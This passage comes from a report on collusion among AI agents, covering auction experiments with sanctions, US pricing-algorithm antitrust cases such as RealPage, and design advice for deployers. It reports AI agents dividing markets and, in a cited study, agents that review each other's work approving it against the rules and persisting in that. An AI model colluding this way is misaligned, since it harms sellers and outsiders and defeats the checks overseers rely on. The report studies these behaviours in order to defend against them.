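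The table gives results for 90 runs under each condition. The score ranges from 0 to 4 and measures how far the firms divided the market compared with ordinary competition.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made almost no difference on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored higher with it than without it. Sanctions lowered the score for all six combinations of models. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

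Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect with a simple condition. If collusion earns a firm Δπ more per round than competition, and a sanction that costs S follows with probability p, then collusion doesn't pay when

pS ≥ Δπ.

Suppose the price of each product is 100 minus half its total output, and each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. These figures come from an earlier experiment that the study set out to replicate. A firm earns about 1,444 a round under competition and 1,800 if the two divide the market, so Δπ is about 356. A fine of 35% takes 630, which offsets this gain if the chance of a fine in each round is at least 56%. With a fine of 100%, a 20% chance is enough. In the experiment, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, so a fine also has to cover what the firms gained before then.

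The score measures only how the firms divide the market, so it can miss other forms of collusion. In the illustration, firms that each made 27.5 units of both products would score zero and still earn about 1,510, more than they would under competition. The monitoring program might catch them, since it also checks for output levels that stay too similar.

Unlike leniency, fines also deter a common owner, but they would be harder to use in a strategy-proof auction. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues knew the firms' costs and the demand for their products, so they could calculate the competitive outcome. A seller holds an auction because it doesn't know what the bidders would pay, and a ring member who bids low looks like someone who doesn't much want the item.

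Removing the profit from collusion may also come too late to stop it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied agents that checked each other's work and had begun to approve it against the rules. Their collusion outlasted the incentive that had started it, and ended when Cahyono wiped their memory or removed the underlying cause of the collusion. The agents were working on a shared task, not trading in a market, but the result suggests that an operator who breaks up a ring should reset its members' memory as well as fine their owners. A reset would not help if an owner had ordered the collusion, because the owner could repeat the order.

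### Competitors that use one algorithm

Competition law already deals with a related problem, in which rival firms let the same software set their prices. The best-known case is against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the US government's allegations that landlords fed the software confidential data about their leases, and that it used the data to recommend rents to their competitors. The government also alleged that the software had "guardrails", rules that overrode its normal calculations in ways that tended to push rents up.

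In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a settlement with RealPage. The company may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and any such data it uses to train its models must be at least twelve months old. It must let landlords reject its recommendations, any limits on price cuts must match those on price rises, and a monitor will check compliance. Rico (2025) reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords, and *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court approved a settlement of that suit in October 2026. Neither settlement decided whether sharing a pricing algorithm is illegal.

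Two appeals courts have come closer to an answer, in cases about hotels that used software from the same supplier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, applies only if competitors have made some kind of agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim against hotels that had each bought a licence independently, where the software did not share their confidential data. The Third Circuit revived a claim against Atlantic City casino-hotels in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). The guests who sued allege that the hotels gave the software confidential prices and occupancy figures and, 90% of the time, charged the rates it recommended. The court found that this could amount to an agreement, but it has not yet heard evidence on whether the allegations are true.

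Holland & Knight (2026) conclude that antitrust claims over pricing algorithms tend to survive when competitors pool confidential data and to fail when they don't. California's amended antitrust law, in force since January 2026, goes further by covering any pricing algorithm that has at least two users and uses competitors' data, as Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) adds that the law prohibits coercing others into adopting such an algorithm's prices and makes it easier to bring a case.

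These rules do not cover some kinds of coordination among AI agents. Owners who independently buy the same model and pool no data have probably made no agreement under federal law, even if their agents all keep prices high. An owner who coordinates its own agents has made no agreement with a competitor either. Market operators will therefore have to deal with many of these cases themselves.

### What a deployer can do

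The deployer of an auction, vote or shared resource for AI agents should first count the owners and models as well as the agents. Ten thousand agents may belong to 25 owners and run on three models. The deployer can require a verified owner and a declared model for every account, and can take a deposit from each owner. Counting models shows how many agents might change their behaviour together after a single update, though it won't reveal a ring of colluding agents.

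The deployer can then limit each owner's share. In the earlier market with 1,000 buyers, an owner who withholds bids could gain at most about 17 per agent under a 10% limit, but only about 3 under a 2% limit. Votes need a tighter limit, because a well-placed 1% of the voters could usually change the result of the random elections described earlier. Where the rules allow it, the deployer can also let an owner submit one bid for everything it wants, which often removes the reason to pose as several bidders.

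The next choice is the rule itself, and it depends on who is likely to collude:

- If bidders can pay one another and there is enough for everyone, a posted price works well.
- If items are scarce and the deployer has some idea who is colluding, the conditional posted-price mechanism may do better.
- If owners can hide behind extra accounts, the deployer needs a false-name-proof rule, or evidence that VCG is safe for the items on sale.
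- If the owners are separate and can't easily pay one another, top trading cycles can assign goods and a median can set a single number, such as a budget.

Before launch, the deployer should test the chosen rule with agents that are trying to exploit it. The agents should first act alone, as a baseline. They should then play with a private message channel, with instructions to maximise their joint profit, and finally as copies that can't communicate. Each test should run for many rounds, because agents may need time to learn to take turns. In every test, the deployer should measure how much the seller and the outsiders lose and record what the agents write to each other. It should repeat the tests whenever a large owner joins or a widely used model changes.
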